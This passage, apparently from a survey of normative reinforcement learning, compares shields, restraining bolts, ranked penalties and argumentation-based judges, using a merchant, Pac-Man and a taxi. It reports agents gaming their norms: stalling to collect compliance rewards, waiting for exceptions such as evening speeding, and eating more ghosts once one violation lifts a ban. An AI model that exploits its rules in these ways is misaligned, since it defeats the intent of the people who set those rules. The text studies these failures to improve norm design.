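| 2 | Go to "violated" | Go to 0 |
| Violated | Stay | Stay |

Suppose the robot spends two steps on a bomb, steps off, and then spends three steps on another bomb. The automaton goes through states 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2 and ends in "violated". The automaton's current state contains everything about the past that matters to the norm. A Q-learning agent chooses actions based only on its own current state, so it can learn a norm about time if designers add the automaton's state to what it observes.

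Both sample norms are safety properties, which means that any violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. A duty to visit the market eventually is not a safety property, because the merchant may still go no matter how long he has stayed away. The kind of shield described next enforces only safety properties.

### A shield computed in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the shield to learning agents. One of their examples is an agent that controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

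The shield forbids the agent to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and nothing might flow out, so a tank holding 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve could open again.

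Nobody wrote the numbers 93 and 4 into the norms. The program works them out before the agent takes its first action:

1. It translates the norms into an automaton.
2. It takes a second automaton, called the abstraction, which people write to describe what the surroundings can do. For the tank, this covers how the water level can change but not how much energy the heater uses.
3. It combines the two into a game between the agent and its surroundings. The agent loses if it violates a norm.
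4. It finds every position from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the surroundings do. The standard method starts with all positions where no norm is broken, removes those where no action is certain to stay within the set, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking.
5. It allows an action only if the action is certain to lead to one of the remaining positions.

The game for the tank has 602 positions. In the corridor where four compliant moves led Pac-Man into a trap, step 4 would remove the position with Pac-Man in cell 4 and the ghost in cell 2. The shield would therefore block the move east at the junction, and nobody would need to write a danger rule for it.

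A shield can act before the agent chooses, giving it a list of allowed actions as the supervisor does. It can also act after the agent chooses, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, which works even if the policy is already fixed. An agent trained with a shield still needs it after training. The agent may have learned to choose unsafe actions because the shield always replaced them.

### What the shield guarantees, and on what condition

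Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind the shield never violates the norms, even at the start of training, and always has at least one action left. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

Both proofs assume that the abstraction is right. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank. The game counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in surroundings that fit the abstraction. In the tank example, after such a departure the agent's surroundings would be unpredictable, and the shield would no longer block any actions.

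The team call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable. If an action is safe only in some situations, somebody has to know which ones. The model can be coarse, however. In a driving simulation, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

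On the grid with bombs, the program computed a shield in two seconds, using an exact model. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. The team also tried an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions, but unlike the others, it never reached the maximum score.

A shield that prepares for the worst case can be too strict where chance plays a large part. Neufeld describes a probabilistic version by Jansen and colleagues, which computes how likely each action is to lead to a violation and blocks actions for which that probability is too high. Someone has to supply the probabilities used in this calculation and set the threshold for blocking an action.

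### Why norms are harder than safety limits

The guarantee requires that the agent can always comply. If every course of action might lead to a violation, step 4 also removes the starting position, and no shield can give the guarantee. The original supervisor would instead choose a lesser evil.

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) examines how well temporal logic can represent norms, and Neufeld's dissertation includes the analysis. The paper first proves that no temporal formula can mean "this is obligatory". Suppose a formula O meant that the merchant is obliged to stay out of danger, and was true of exactly the traces that comply. Then ¬O would mean that he has no such obligation, which amounts to a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it and makes ¬O true. A trace in which the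 merchant stays out of danger would therefore make both O and ¬O true, which is impossible.

A formula can still describe the traces that comply with a norm, as G ¬danger does. This works for many norms, but exceptions and conflicts take extra effort. Temporal logic has no defeasible rules, so the designer has to write each exception into the norm's condition. For example, if a merchant is forbidden to collect wood but permitted to when he has none, the formula forbids collecting wood only when he already has some. If two norms conflict, the designer restricts the weaker one to cases where the stronger one does not apply.

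The team automated this work with the SPINdle theorem prover. Their program tries every combination of facts, records those in which the prover finds a violation, and writes a formula that excludes them. In one example, people must save electricity when a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The program produces:

- G ¬(on ∧ empty)

This formula is correct, but it no longer mentions saving electricity, so a reader cannot tell why the lights must be off. As with the lookup table, each additional fact doubles the number of combinations.

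Actions are also hard to express because these methods use formulas that describe states. The team translated "cut wood from a tree" as being at a tree now and at loose wood in the next step. A ban on that transition would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lay.

Contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the merchant's duty to negotiate if he enters a dangerous area, are the hardest case. On his way to the market, he can avoid the second such area but not the first. The team worked out by hand what he would do under two different formulas:

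| What the formula requires | What the merchant does |
| --- | --- |
| Full compliance | Never leaves the area around his home |
| Negotiating whenever he is in danger | Goes through both dangerous areas and gives up his goods in each |

The agent should go through the first area, give up its goods there and avoid the second area. Neither formula produces this behavior. An agent that fully complies never enters danger, so the duty to negotiate has no effect, just as a duty to murder gently has no effect on someone who never murders. If negotiating is enough to comply, the duty to avoid danger has no effect. A trace either satisfies a formula or it doesn't, so a trace with one violation counts the same as a trace with ten.

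### A bolt that pays for compliance

A restraining bolt can tell one violation from ten because it adjusts the reward and leaves every action available. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It consists of temporal formulas, each with its own reward:

{(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₙ, rₙ)}

An automaton tracks each formula while the agent acts. The agent observes the automata's states along with its own, and receives

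R′ = R + the sum of rᵢ for every formula φᵢ that currently holds

Here R is the usual reward. The agent then learns by ordinary Q-learning, without a model of its environment. Each norm has its own reward, so the designer can set one for the duty to avoid danger and another for the duty to negotiate.

Many norms are conditional, which makes it risky to reward compliance. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), by two of the researchers involved, gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. The car complies whenever there are no pedestrians, so the restraining bolt also rewards it for driving around empty streets.

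*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a small map. The merchant starts in a dangerous area and passes a rock and a tree on his way to the market. He earns 50 points for each resource he extracts and 100 for each one he delivers. The norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays him r points for every step in which he does not do so. He has three main options:

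| Option | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Obey: take only the ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: take the ore and the wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall: make 15 hopeless attempts to escape the bandits, then lose 50 points | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

The discount factor γ is 0.9. Obeying is worth more than disobeying only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.1

But obeying yields more total reward than stalling only if r is below about 60.0, because stalling lasts five steps longer and the bolt gives a reward for each of them. No value of r meets both conditions. Depending on r, the merchant either takes the wood or stays with the bandits and collects rewards for not cutting down trees.

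### A bolt that penalises violations

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore reversed the restraining bolt. Their normative restraining bolt subtracts points whenever the agent violates a norm. For the ban on taking wood, the formula for a violation is F(tree ∧ extract). The approach follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a rule whose violation necessarily brings a sanction.

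On the small map, stalling now earns nothing. With the same numbers, obeying is worth about 75.4 points and stalling about −10.3, so obeying is the best of the three options for any penalty above 103.1.

The team made three other changes:

- Formulas can mention actions as well as states, so "extract" needs no translation into a change of state.
- A permission adds back the points that the violation subtracts. If taking wood costs 100 points, an exception for a merchant who has none gives him 100.
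- The automaton resets after a violation. Otherwise a formula such as F danger would remain true from the first violation onwards, and the bolt could not penalise a second violation separately.

In the main case study, the merchant has the two norms that defeated the temporal formulas:

| Norm | Violation formula | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out of dangerous areas | F danger | 5 |
| If attacked in one, give up the goods | F(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | 120 |

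When bandits attack, the merchant pays a penalty of 5 points if he unloads his goods and 125 if he fights. The team made him keep moving towards the market, which forced him through the first dangerous area. After 5000 training games, he unloaded his goods there and then avoided the second area, although the route through it offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset he would have entered the second area too, because he would have faced the penalty either way.

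The norm about sunset also worked: with a penalty of 50 points for arriving late, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route to reach the market in time. The original supervisor's logic has no operators for such deadlines. The bolt also does not require running a theorem prover during training, because the program can store each automaton as a table.

The bolt brings back the problem of setting penalties, which the team solved by trial and error. The penalty for breaking the norm to negotiate has to be large (120, against 5 for the norm to stay out of danger) because the merchant gains so much by fighting and keeping his goods. A reader could wrongly conclude from these numbers that negotiating matters 24 times as much as staying out of danger.

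### Ranking the norms and computing the penalties

In a follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), people rank the norms and an algorithm sets the penalties. The method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which trains an agent on several goals at once. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each norm and another for its task. The algorithm then looks for the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking.

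In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid danger. With only the norm against danger, he circled near his home until time ran out. When he had both norms, he went through the first dangerous area, which he had to cross to reach the market, and avoided the second.

The algorithm set the penalty at 15.5 points for arriving late and 57.5 for entering danger, even though the norm against arriving late is more important. People therefore have to read the priorities from the ranking, not the penalties. For the two norms about danger and negotiation, the algorithm found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were sufficient, whereas the team had earlier chosen 5 and 120 by hand.

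Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the agent learns an optimal policy with these penalties, it minimizes expected violations of the highest-ranked norm first, then of the second, and so on. Violations that happen later count for less, as with the violation values in the previous section. The proof does not cover an agent whose learned policy is not optimal.

The computation is slow, taking about 2.5 hours for the norms about sunset and danger on one core of a server processor with up to 256 GB of memory available. The time can grow exponentially with the number of states, and every automaton multiplies that number. The algorithm also extends value iteration, which normally needs the probability of every outcome of every action. Computing the penalties therefore appears to require a model of the environment, even though the agent learns without one.

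Separate Q-values make some norm changes easy, because people can switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero. In one test, the merchant was forbidden to take wood at first, but after 15 time steps he was allowed to take it if he had none. He left the first tree alone, took wood from the second and took no more after that. Such a switch may require new penalties, but people can reuse the most demanding part of the computation. This method does not work for a norm that the agent has never trained on, because the agent has no Q-values for that norm.

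All these results come from small grids where the agent could store a value for every state. A benchmark from November 2026 suggests that penalties alone may work badly for agents that use neural networks. In *NormGym* (2026), agents had to work out a hidden norm, partly from public signals of disapproval. These are the results for agents with two types of network, on a layout they had trained on:

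| Network | Penalties | Completed the task | Completed the task and complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| CNN | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| CNN | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties, 20 points for breaking the norm and 5 for a collision, mostly stopped the agents from doing the task. Frequent waiting may explain this, as it did for cautious Pac-Man. The test changed both penalties at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the norm penalty. It also differs from a restraining bolt, which uses an automaton to give the agent a signal of how close it is to a violation. Still, the test shows that a penalty can make an agent passive without making it much more compliant.

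### Improving a policy within a norm

Another approach rewards the agent only for its mission and uses norms to limit which policies it may use to pursue that mission. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home-care robot whose mission is to give reminders about medication, help with showers and make breakfast as quickly as possible. Social norms might require a different order, such as breakfast after the shower and medication after breakfast, except on fasting days.

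They write norms in a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. In this logic, an agent ought to bring something about if it holds whenever the agent acts optimally, which means choosing the actions with the highest expected utility. The content of a norm can include a probability, for example:

- P≥0.85 (¬hazard U goal)

This requires the agent to reach the goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 85%.

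If the utility in this definition were the mission's reward, the robot's duty would simply be to do its job as fast as possible. Makarova and Abbas therefore assume a second, implicit reward from which the norms follow. The agent should find the policy that is best for the mission among all those that are optimal under the implicit reward. But nobody has written this second reward down, and the authors point out a circularity. To decide which courses of events deserve a high utility, people may need a logical criterion, which is what the norm was supposed to provide. The algorithm avoids the issue by taking the formula as given:

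1. Start with a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. In each state, compute the probability that each action would satisfy the formula if the agent followed its current policy afterwards.
3. Discard the actions whose probability is below the threshold.
4. Switch to the remaining action that is best for the mission, if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Step 2 requires the transition probabilities, so the algorithm needs more knowledge than a shield or a hand-tuned bolt.

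Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the final policy satisfies the norm and is a local optimum, meaning no change of action in a single state could improve it without breaking the norm. A local optimum can be far from the best policy. In a six-state model of a robot, where the norm required a 30% chance of reaching a certain state, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Random exploration helped, but for a norm about avoiding a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

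The claim that the final policy satisfies the norm also seems to have a gap. The norm concerns the probability from the starting state, but step 3 applies the same threshold to each state separately. Suppose the agent must reach a goal with a probability of at least 50%. From the start, it has a 50% chance of arriving at a junction and otherwise gets stuck. At the junction, one action always leads to the goal, while another earns more reward but reaches the goal only half the time. With the first action, the probability from the start is exactly 50%, which satisfies the norm. The second action also meets the threshold at the junction, so the algorithm switches to it, and the probability from the start falls to 25%. Rechecking the probability from the starting state after every change would prevent this.

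### Guarantees, knowledge and changes to a norm

| | Shield | Ordered restraining bolt | Constrained policy improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee | No violations, even during training | Fewest expected violations, in order of rank, once the policy is optimal | Norm satisfied with a set probability (but see the gap above) |
| Required knowledge | What can happen, without probabilities | None for learning, but apparently a full model for computing the penalties | Probability of every outcome |
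| When violations are unavoidable | No shield exists | Accepts violations of lower-ranked norms first | Fails if no policy reaches the threshold |
| Changing a norm | Compute a new shield | Switch a learned norm on or off, or train on a new one | Run the algorithm again |

A shield suits norms that the agent must never break and can always keep, such as not overflowing a tank. Its guarantee is the strongest of the three and the only one that holds while the agent is learning. For the merchant, who cannot leave home without entering danger, a bolt is the better choice because it can make him limit the damage. Makarova and Abbas allow a fixed risk of violation, but they leave conflicts between norms for later work.

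Changing a norm is easiest when the policy was trained without it, because the owner can then put a new shield after the policy without changing the policy itself. If the agent trained behind the old shield, a stricter one may remove actions the agent relies on, as the ban on power pellets did to Pac-Man, and a looser one may allow actions the agent never tried and whose value it has not learned. With a restraining bolt, the learned values include the norm's effects, so even a small change to the wording of a formula can require retraining.

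## Pinocchio's taxi: several stakeholders judge one agent

The systems described so far all start from a settled list of norms, but a machine's stakeholders may not agree on one. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, describe a smart home that monitors its air and detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the law have conflicting norms that bear on this choice.

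Alcaraz designed a system for disagreements between stakeholders called π-NoCCHIO, a play on Pinocchio in which π stands for the policy and "No" for "normative". It trains an agent, here a simulated taxi, on verdicts that combine the arguments of several stakeholders. As in Neufeld's design, the agent learns a separate violation value for each action. The judging part draws on two other designs that use attack graphs: Jiminy, an advisor that settles disagreements between stakeholders by argument, and AJAR, in which judging agents turn arguments into a reward.

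### Which arguments survive

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to evaluate a dispute by looking only at which arguments attack which, whatever they say. In an attack graph, each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow. Alcaraz gives an example with four arguments, a to d. The contents here are invented:

- a: "We should have a picnic in the park."
- b: "The forecast says it will rain." (attacks a)
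- c: "The forecast must be wrong, because the sky is clear." (attacks b)
- d: "It has just started to rain." (attacks a and c)

A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of them attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. The grounded extension is the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. A simple procedure finds it:

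1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks. Here that is d.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted one attacks. This removes a and c.
3. Accept every argument that has no attackers left. The only attacker of b was c, so b is in.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The grounded extension is {b, d}, and the picnic is cancelled. Argument c defeated b, but d defeated c and so reinstated b.

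Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, and a computer can find it quickly. But it is cautious: if two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, it includes neither. Preferred extensions, the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their members, are less cautious. In this case there would be two, one for each argument, and choosing between them would require some other method.

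### Jiminy and the smart home

Stakeholders can't hold a discussion every time a machine has to act. Jiminy therefore contains a model of each one, called an avatar, made up of norms that the stakeholder supplied in advance. In the smart home, these norms and the house's observations produce five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, which the parents should hear about, and once they know, nobody should alert the police |
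| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the house should alert the police |
| C | Manufacturer | The house should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it |
| D | Child | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational |

E defeats D, and B conflicts with both A and C. The two preferred extensions are therefore {B, E}, which supports alerting the police, and {A, C, E}, which doesn't.

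The 2018 version decides between them by ranking the values behind the norms, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Liao and colleagues consider two rules for comparing whole sets of values. Under the "democratic" rule, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has one ranked at least as high. Only B's side includes legality, so B wins and the house alerts the police. Under the "elitist" rule, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie. So whether the house reports the teenager to the police depends on the choice between these rules, a technical detail the family would probably never notice.

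The house can also use the graph to justify an action by naming the argument for it, what attacked that argument, and what defeated each attacker. Liao and colleagues add that a good explanation should contrast the winning set with the losing one, because people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

The final version, which Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) presented in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drops the fixed ranking because stakeholders may not agree on one. It looks for a recommendation without conflicting obligations at four levels, and goes to the next only if a conflict remains:

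1. Work out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately.
2. Put all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph.
3. Combine the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. Apply Jiminy's own rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in which circumstances.

Their example is a smart speaker in Norway that overhears a serious threat to society. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission in such cases, and the household wants both privacy and a report to the authorities. At the third level, two norms combine to produce a new argument against collecting the data without permission. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and under one of the law's norms, anyone doing business there must comply with the EU's data protection rules.

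At the fourth level, the law outranks the manufacturer whenever the device collects data, and outranks the household whenever the device finds a threat. With these priorities, the speaker should comply with the law and the data protection rules, and report the threat. If it had found no threat, the household would have outranked the law. Liao and colleagues assume somebody has already supplied these priority rules, so the question of who decides now applies to the rules themselves.

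To save time, Jiminy first checks whether a situation is ethically sensitive. Alcaraz objects that it is unclear how Jiminy could check this without starting the reasoning that the check is meant to avoid.

### AJAR: arguments that become a reward

Jiminy advises before an action, whereas AJAR judges afterwards, during training. *AJAR* (2023) applies it to sharing energy responsibly in a smart grid. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis, explains the method in detail. Each judging agent represents one moral value and has its own attack graph. Some arguments in the graph count in favour of the action, some count against it, and others serve only to attack. After each action, the judge goes through three steps:

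1. It removes the arguments that are not true in the current situation.
2. It computes the grounded extension of the rest.
3. It counts the surviving arguments for and against the action.

In the version that Alcaraz gives, the score is

score = for / (for + against), or ½ if there are none of either kind

AJAR then combines the scores of all the judges into a single reward.

Suppose an agent learns to hoard energy at one step and give it away at the next, because giving earns a high score. The designer can add the argument "the agent hoarded energy at the previous step", which attacks "the agent gave energy away". If no other arguments apply and the new one only attacks, the score for giving falls from 1 to ½. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* notes that a run of rewards such as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 might reveal a problem, but the list of active arguments identifies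 it. Regulators and other outsiders can also inspect the graph without reading code.

AJAR also adds the task reward to the same total, so an agent can make up for a bad moral score by doing its task well. Alcaraz accepts such compromises between moral values but not for norms, which an agent has to follow. π-NoCCHIO therefore keeps the graphs but turns the result into a separate violation signal.

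### The taxi beside the car park

In π-NoCCHIO, the stakeholders argue about whether a norm applied to what the agent has just done. Each norm has its own graph of arguments and is itself one of them. The norm is in force if it is in the grounded extension. If an exception defeats it, the norm is suspended, and breaking it does not count as a violation.

Alcaraz works through a case with two stakeholders, a taxi company and law enforcement. One norm forbids speeding and another forbids stopping on the road. At 16:23, a taxi in service has stopped on a city road at a customer's request, close to an almost empty car park. The judging component handles the norm against stopping as follows:

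1. It turns the state into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road", "is a taxi" and "in the city".
2. It applies the stakeholders' constitutive norms to turn these facts into arguments. For example, a car park within 40 metres with at least 10 free spaces counts as "parking spot near".
3. It builds the graph. The company's argument, "the vehicle is a taxi", attacks the norm. The law's argument, "parking spot near", attacks the company's.
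4. It computes the grounded extension. Nothing attacks "parking spot near", so that argument stands and defeats the taxi exception. This reinstates the norm.
5. It compares the norm with the facts. The norm is in force and the taxi has stopped, so the signal is −1.

The speeding norm likewise stays in force, because the law allows no exceptions in cities and so overrides the company's exception for empty roads. But a stationary taxi isn't speeding, so this norm adds 0 and the total is −1.

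The full graph for stopping contains two more arguments, and the verdict changes with the circumstances:

| The taxi stops on the road | Argument against the taxi exception | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In service, with no parking nearby | None | No violation |
| Near free parking | "Parking spot near" (law) | Violation |
| Off duty | "Not in service" (company) | Violation |
| On a highway | "High-speed road" (law) | Violation |

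The original supervisor's theorem prover could reach the same verdicts if someone added a rule against stopping near free parking and ranked it above the taxi exception. The main difference is that the graph assigns each argument to a stakeholder, so a reader can see that the company asked for the exception and the law limited it.

When two arguments attack each other, the verdict also depends on who owns them, because π-NoCCHIO uses a fixed ranking of the stakeholders. Jiminy's rules, by contrast, depend on the circumstances. If the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict, the norm stays out of the grounded extension and the agent receives no violation signal. Liao and colleagues warn that the grounded extension easily leads to empty recommendations. For the taxi, an empty result counts as no violation, so a deadlock between stakeholders would teach it that the norm does not apply.

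A company may be able to pay someone to write its avatar, but most users lack the time and expertise to write their own. Alcaraz therefore proposes ARIA, an algorithm that extracts an attack graph from records of past behaviour. People could still read the graph, but the user would not have written its arguments and may not have approved them.

### Four actions and a margin of tolerance

Alcaraz uses made-up values to illustrate how the trained agent chooses an action when a taxi's customer is waiting nearby. Picking the customer up earns 100 points, each time step of waiting loses a point, and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

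| Action | Q-value | Violation value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

Lexicographic selection leaves only two actions, driving at 30 km/h and driving at 50 km/h. Driving at 50 km/h has the higher Q-value, so the taxi drives to the car park at that speed. An agent that considered only the reward would have stopped in the road.

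Each violation here counts as 1, because the basic version treats all norms as equally important. Alcaraz suggests giving each norm its own weight or its own signal, but the tests use neither.

Strict selection can discard a good action because of a tiny error in the learned values, as with two actions that are really equal but have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998. Alcaraz therefore adds a margin of tolerance, δ. The agent keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best one available, and then chooses by reward. Another set of made-up values shows the effect:

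| Action | Q-value | Violation value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 20 | −1 |
| c | 15 | −0.2 |

Strict selection picks a. With δ = 0.3, both a and c pass, and the agent picks c because it has the higher Q-value. Neufeld's threshold is a fixed minimum, but this margin is relative to the best available action. If every action were likely to lead to several violations, the agent could still use reward to choose among the least bad ones.

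The designer can also set the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst violation values. At 10%, the cut-off in this example is −0.1, and the agent goes back to choosing a. (The thesis prints 0.1, but no action could reach a positive cut-off.) Oddly, a percentage margin can make the agent accept a likely violation only because a much worse option has appeared. If a fourth action with a violation value of −10 became available, the gap would grow to 10 and the margin to 1, so b would pass the cut-off and the agent would choose it for its higher reward.

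### Two million steps on a grid

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi picks up a passenger and earns 100 points for delivering them to a building. At each step, it chooses one of four directions and a slow or fast speed. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, going fast, and stopping on the road, though the last two have exceptions. The taxi can collect its passenger on the road, or at a parking spot for a 5-point penalty.

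| Version | What is different | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi-A | Each step costs 1 point, or 0.5 at the fast speed | 77 points out of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | Steps are free until pick-up, which earns a bonus | 140.5 points out of a possible 140.5 |
| Taxi-C | An operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The taxi obeyed |
| Taxi-D | A pavement tile offers a shortcut | Only the agent with a margin took it |

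The maximum for Taxi-A and Taxi-B is the highest score possible without a violation. Training these two versions took 2,000,000 steps and about ten minutes on a laptop. Taxi-A lost its two points because it observes the time only in blocks of five steps. It can't tell when morning is about to turn into day, so it takes a step back instead of picking up its passenger. The time matters because, under the norms, the taxi is off duty in the morning and its exception for stopping doesn't apply.

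Taxi-B first found the passenger on the road and collected the bonus, then learned that stopping there was a violation and gave up the pick-up. Its average reward fell until it found the passenger at the parking spot. It reached the maximum partly by waiting for evening, when an exception lets it drive fast. The next section examines this behavior.

Taxi-C tests the operator override. For each norm, the operator can add one of three labels to what the agent observes: "on" puts the norm in force, "off" suspends it, and "none" leaves it to the judge. The agent has to see these labels during training to learn what they mean, so the test switched the speed limit on at random with a probability of 10%. Alcaraz watched the agent and reports that it complied, but gives no count of violations under the override. The test covers only one norm and one label, "on".

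An override also gives attackers a way to change the agent's behaviour. Alcaraz suggests excluding the most sensitive norms from the override. The agent would never observe a label for them, so nobody could switch them off.

In Taxi-D, the strict agent kept off the pavement, while the agent with a margin of 1 cut across it, committing one violation for a higher reward. The agent applies the margin again at every step, so a margin of 1 does not limit the taxi to one violation in total. On a map with five such shortcuts, it could take all five.

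These tests compare only the two ways of selecting actions. They don't include an agent with an ordinary norm base, so they can't show whether the attack graphs improve compliance. The main evidence for each version comes from a single run of the trained agent. Alcaraz acknowledges that the system offers no formal guarantees and might not learn well with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table.

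### Removing the avatars after training

After training, the taxi acts on its stored values alone, so its owner can remove the avatars from the deployed system. If the taxi later causes harm, investigators can reconnect the avatars, enter the taxi's state at the time of the harm and see which norms were in force. Alcaraz thinks they should need a warrant for this, as the police do to search a house.

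The avatars are removed mainly for privacy. A manufacturer's avatar might reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies, and a stakeholder who fears this may supply as few arguments as possible. Removal also prevents anyone from tampering with the avatars in the vehicle. But Liao and colleagues consider public scrutiny of each stakeholder's norms an advantage of Jiminy. If the avatars are secret, passengers can't see which exceptions the taxi company has claimed for itself.

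The other argument for removal is that Jiminy reasons while the agent is running, which could burden a vehicle's onboard computer. Alcaraz's measurement weakens this concern. A laptop needed only 6 milliseconds on average to find the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, and the graph for stopping near the car park has three arguments. Extracting the facts from camera images may take much longer, but the thesis gives no times for that.

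In return, the taxi loses live checking. Neufeld's supervisor writes violation reports, but a taxi without avatars cannot detect its own violations. Somebody has to notice a problem first, so a taxi that often stops illegally without hurting anyone might never be investigated. Investigators also need a record of the state, including how many parking spaces were free, and the norms in force at the time, just as they do with Neufeld's reports. Alcaraz says only that the avatars would provide hints about why the taxi acted as it did.

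Like other agents that have learned their norms, the taxi must be retrained to take account of revisions. Alcaraz rules out adding a norm to a trained agent, and the same should apply to changing an argument. If the law redefined "near" as 100 metres instead of 40, the taxi would keep using the old distance until someone retrained it. The operator could switch on the norm against stopping in the meantime, but that would also remove the exception for places with no parking at all.

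Another line of work keeps the explicit reasoning in the running agent. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a module that holds moral reasons and an order of priority among them. The module derives obligations from these and uses them as a shield, and a "moral judge" corrects it case by case. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives an example in which the judge teaches an agent on a bridge that rescuing people from the water takes priority over not pushing others off. The correction changes the written order of reasons, so people can read it and reverse it if the judge was wrong.

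## Agents that exploit exceptions to a norm

The taxi that waited for evening so that it could drive fast broke no norm, because an exception applied by then. Every exception in a norm base gives a reward-seeking agent a chance to wait for it in this way. A similar worry had already arisen in two Pac-Man experiments from 2022, where permissions came into force once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost.

### One violation lifts the ban

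Neufeld and colleagues added these permissions to the vegan norm base in two versions. Under "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one, he may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under "switch", once he has eaten a ghost, he may eat only ghosts of that colour, so a vegan Pac-Man who eats an orange ghost is then subject to the vegetarian norms.

The supervisor normally knows only the current state of the game, so the team added facts that persist until the game ends. The fact violated(orange) appears once Pac-Man has eaten the orange ghost, violated(blue) works the same way, and "violated" holds if either does. The permissions themselves are defeaters. For the orange ghost, the rules are:

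- vegan: ⇒O ¬eat(orange)
- all-or-nothing: violated ⇝O eat(orange)
- switch: violated(orange) ⇝O eat(orange)

Suppose Pac-Man has just eaten the blue ghost. Under all-or-nothing, the defeater now applies and no rule outranks it, so the prover can no longer derive the ban on eating the orange ghost. The rules that forbid moving towards that ghost depend on the ban, so they stop applying too. Under switch, violated(orange) is not a fact, so the ban remains. Neither version requires Pac-Man to eat anything. The supervisor stops removing moves once they are permitted, and the hungry policy chooses among them.

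These are the results over 1000 games, with the plain vegan norm for comparison:

| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Violations | Ghosts eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 43 | 43 |
| All-or-nothing | 91.4% | 1231.7 | 55 | 97 |
| Switch | 90.6% | 1215.83 | 57 | 68 |

Pac-Man can eat each ghost twice per game, so a violation allowed him to eat ghosts up to three more times under "all-or-nothing" and a ghost of the same colour once more under "switch". He ate 42 extra ghosts under "all-or-nothing" and 11 under "switch".

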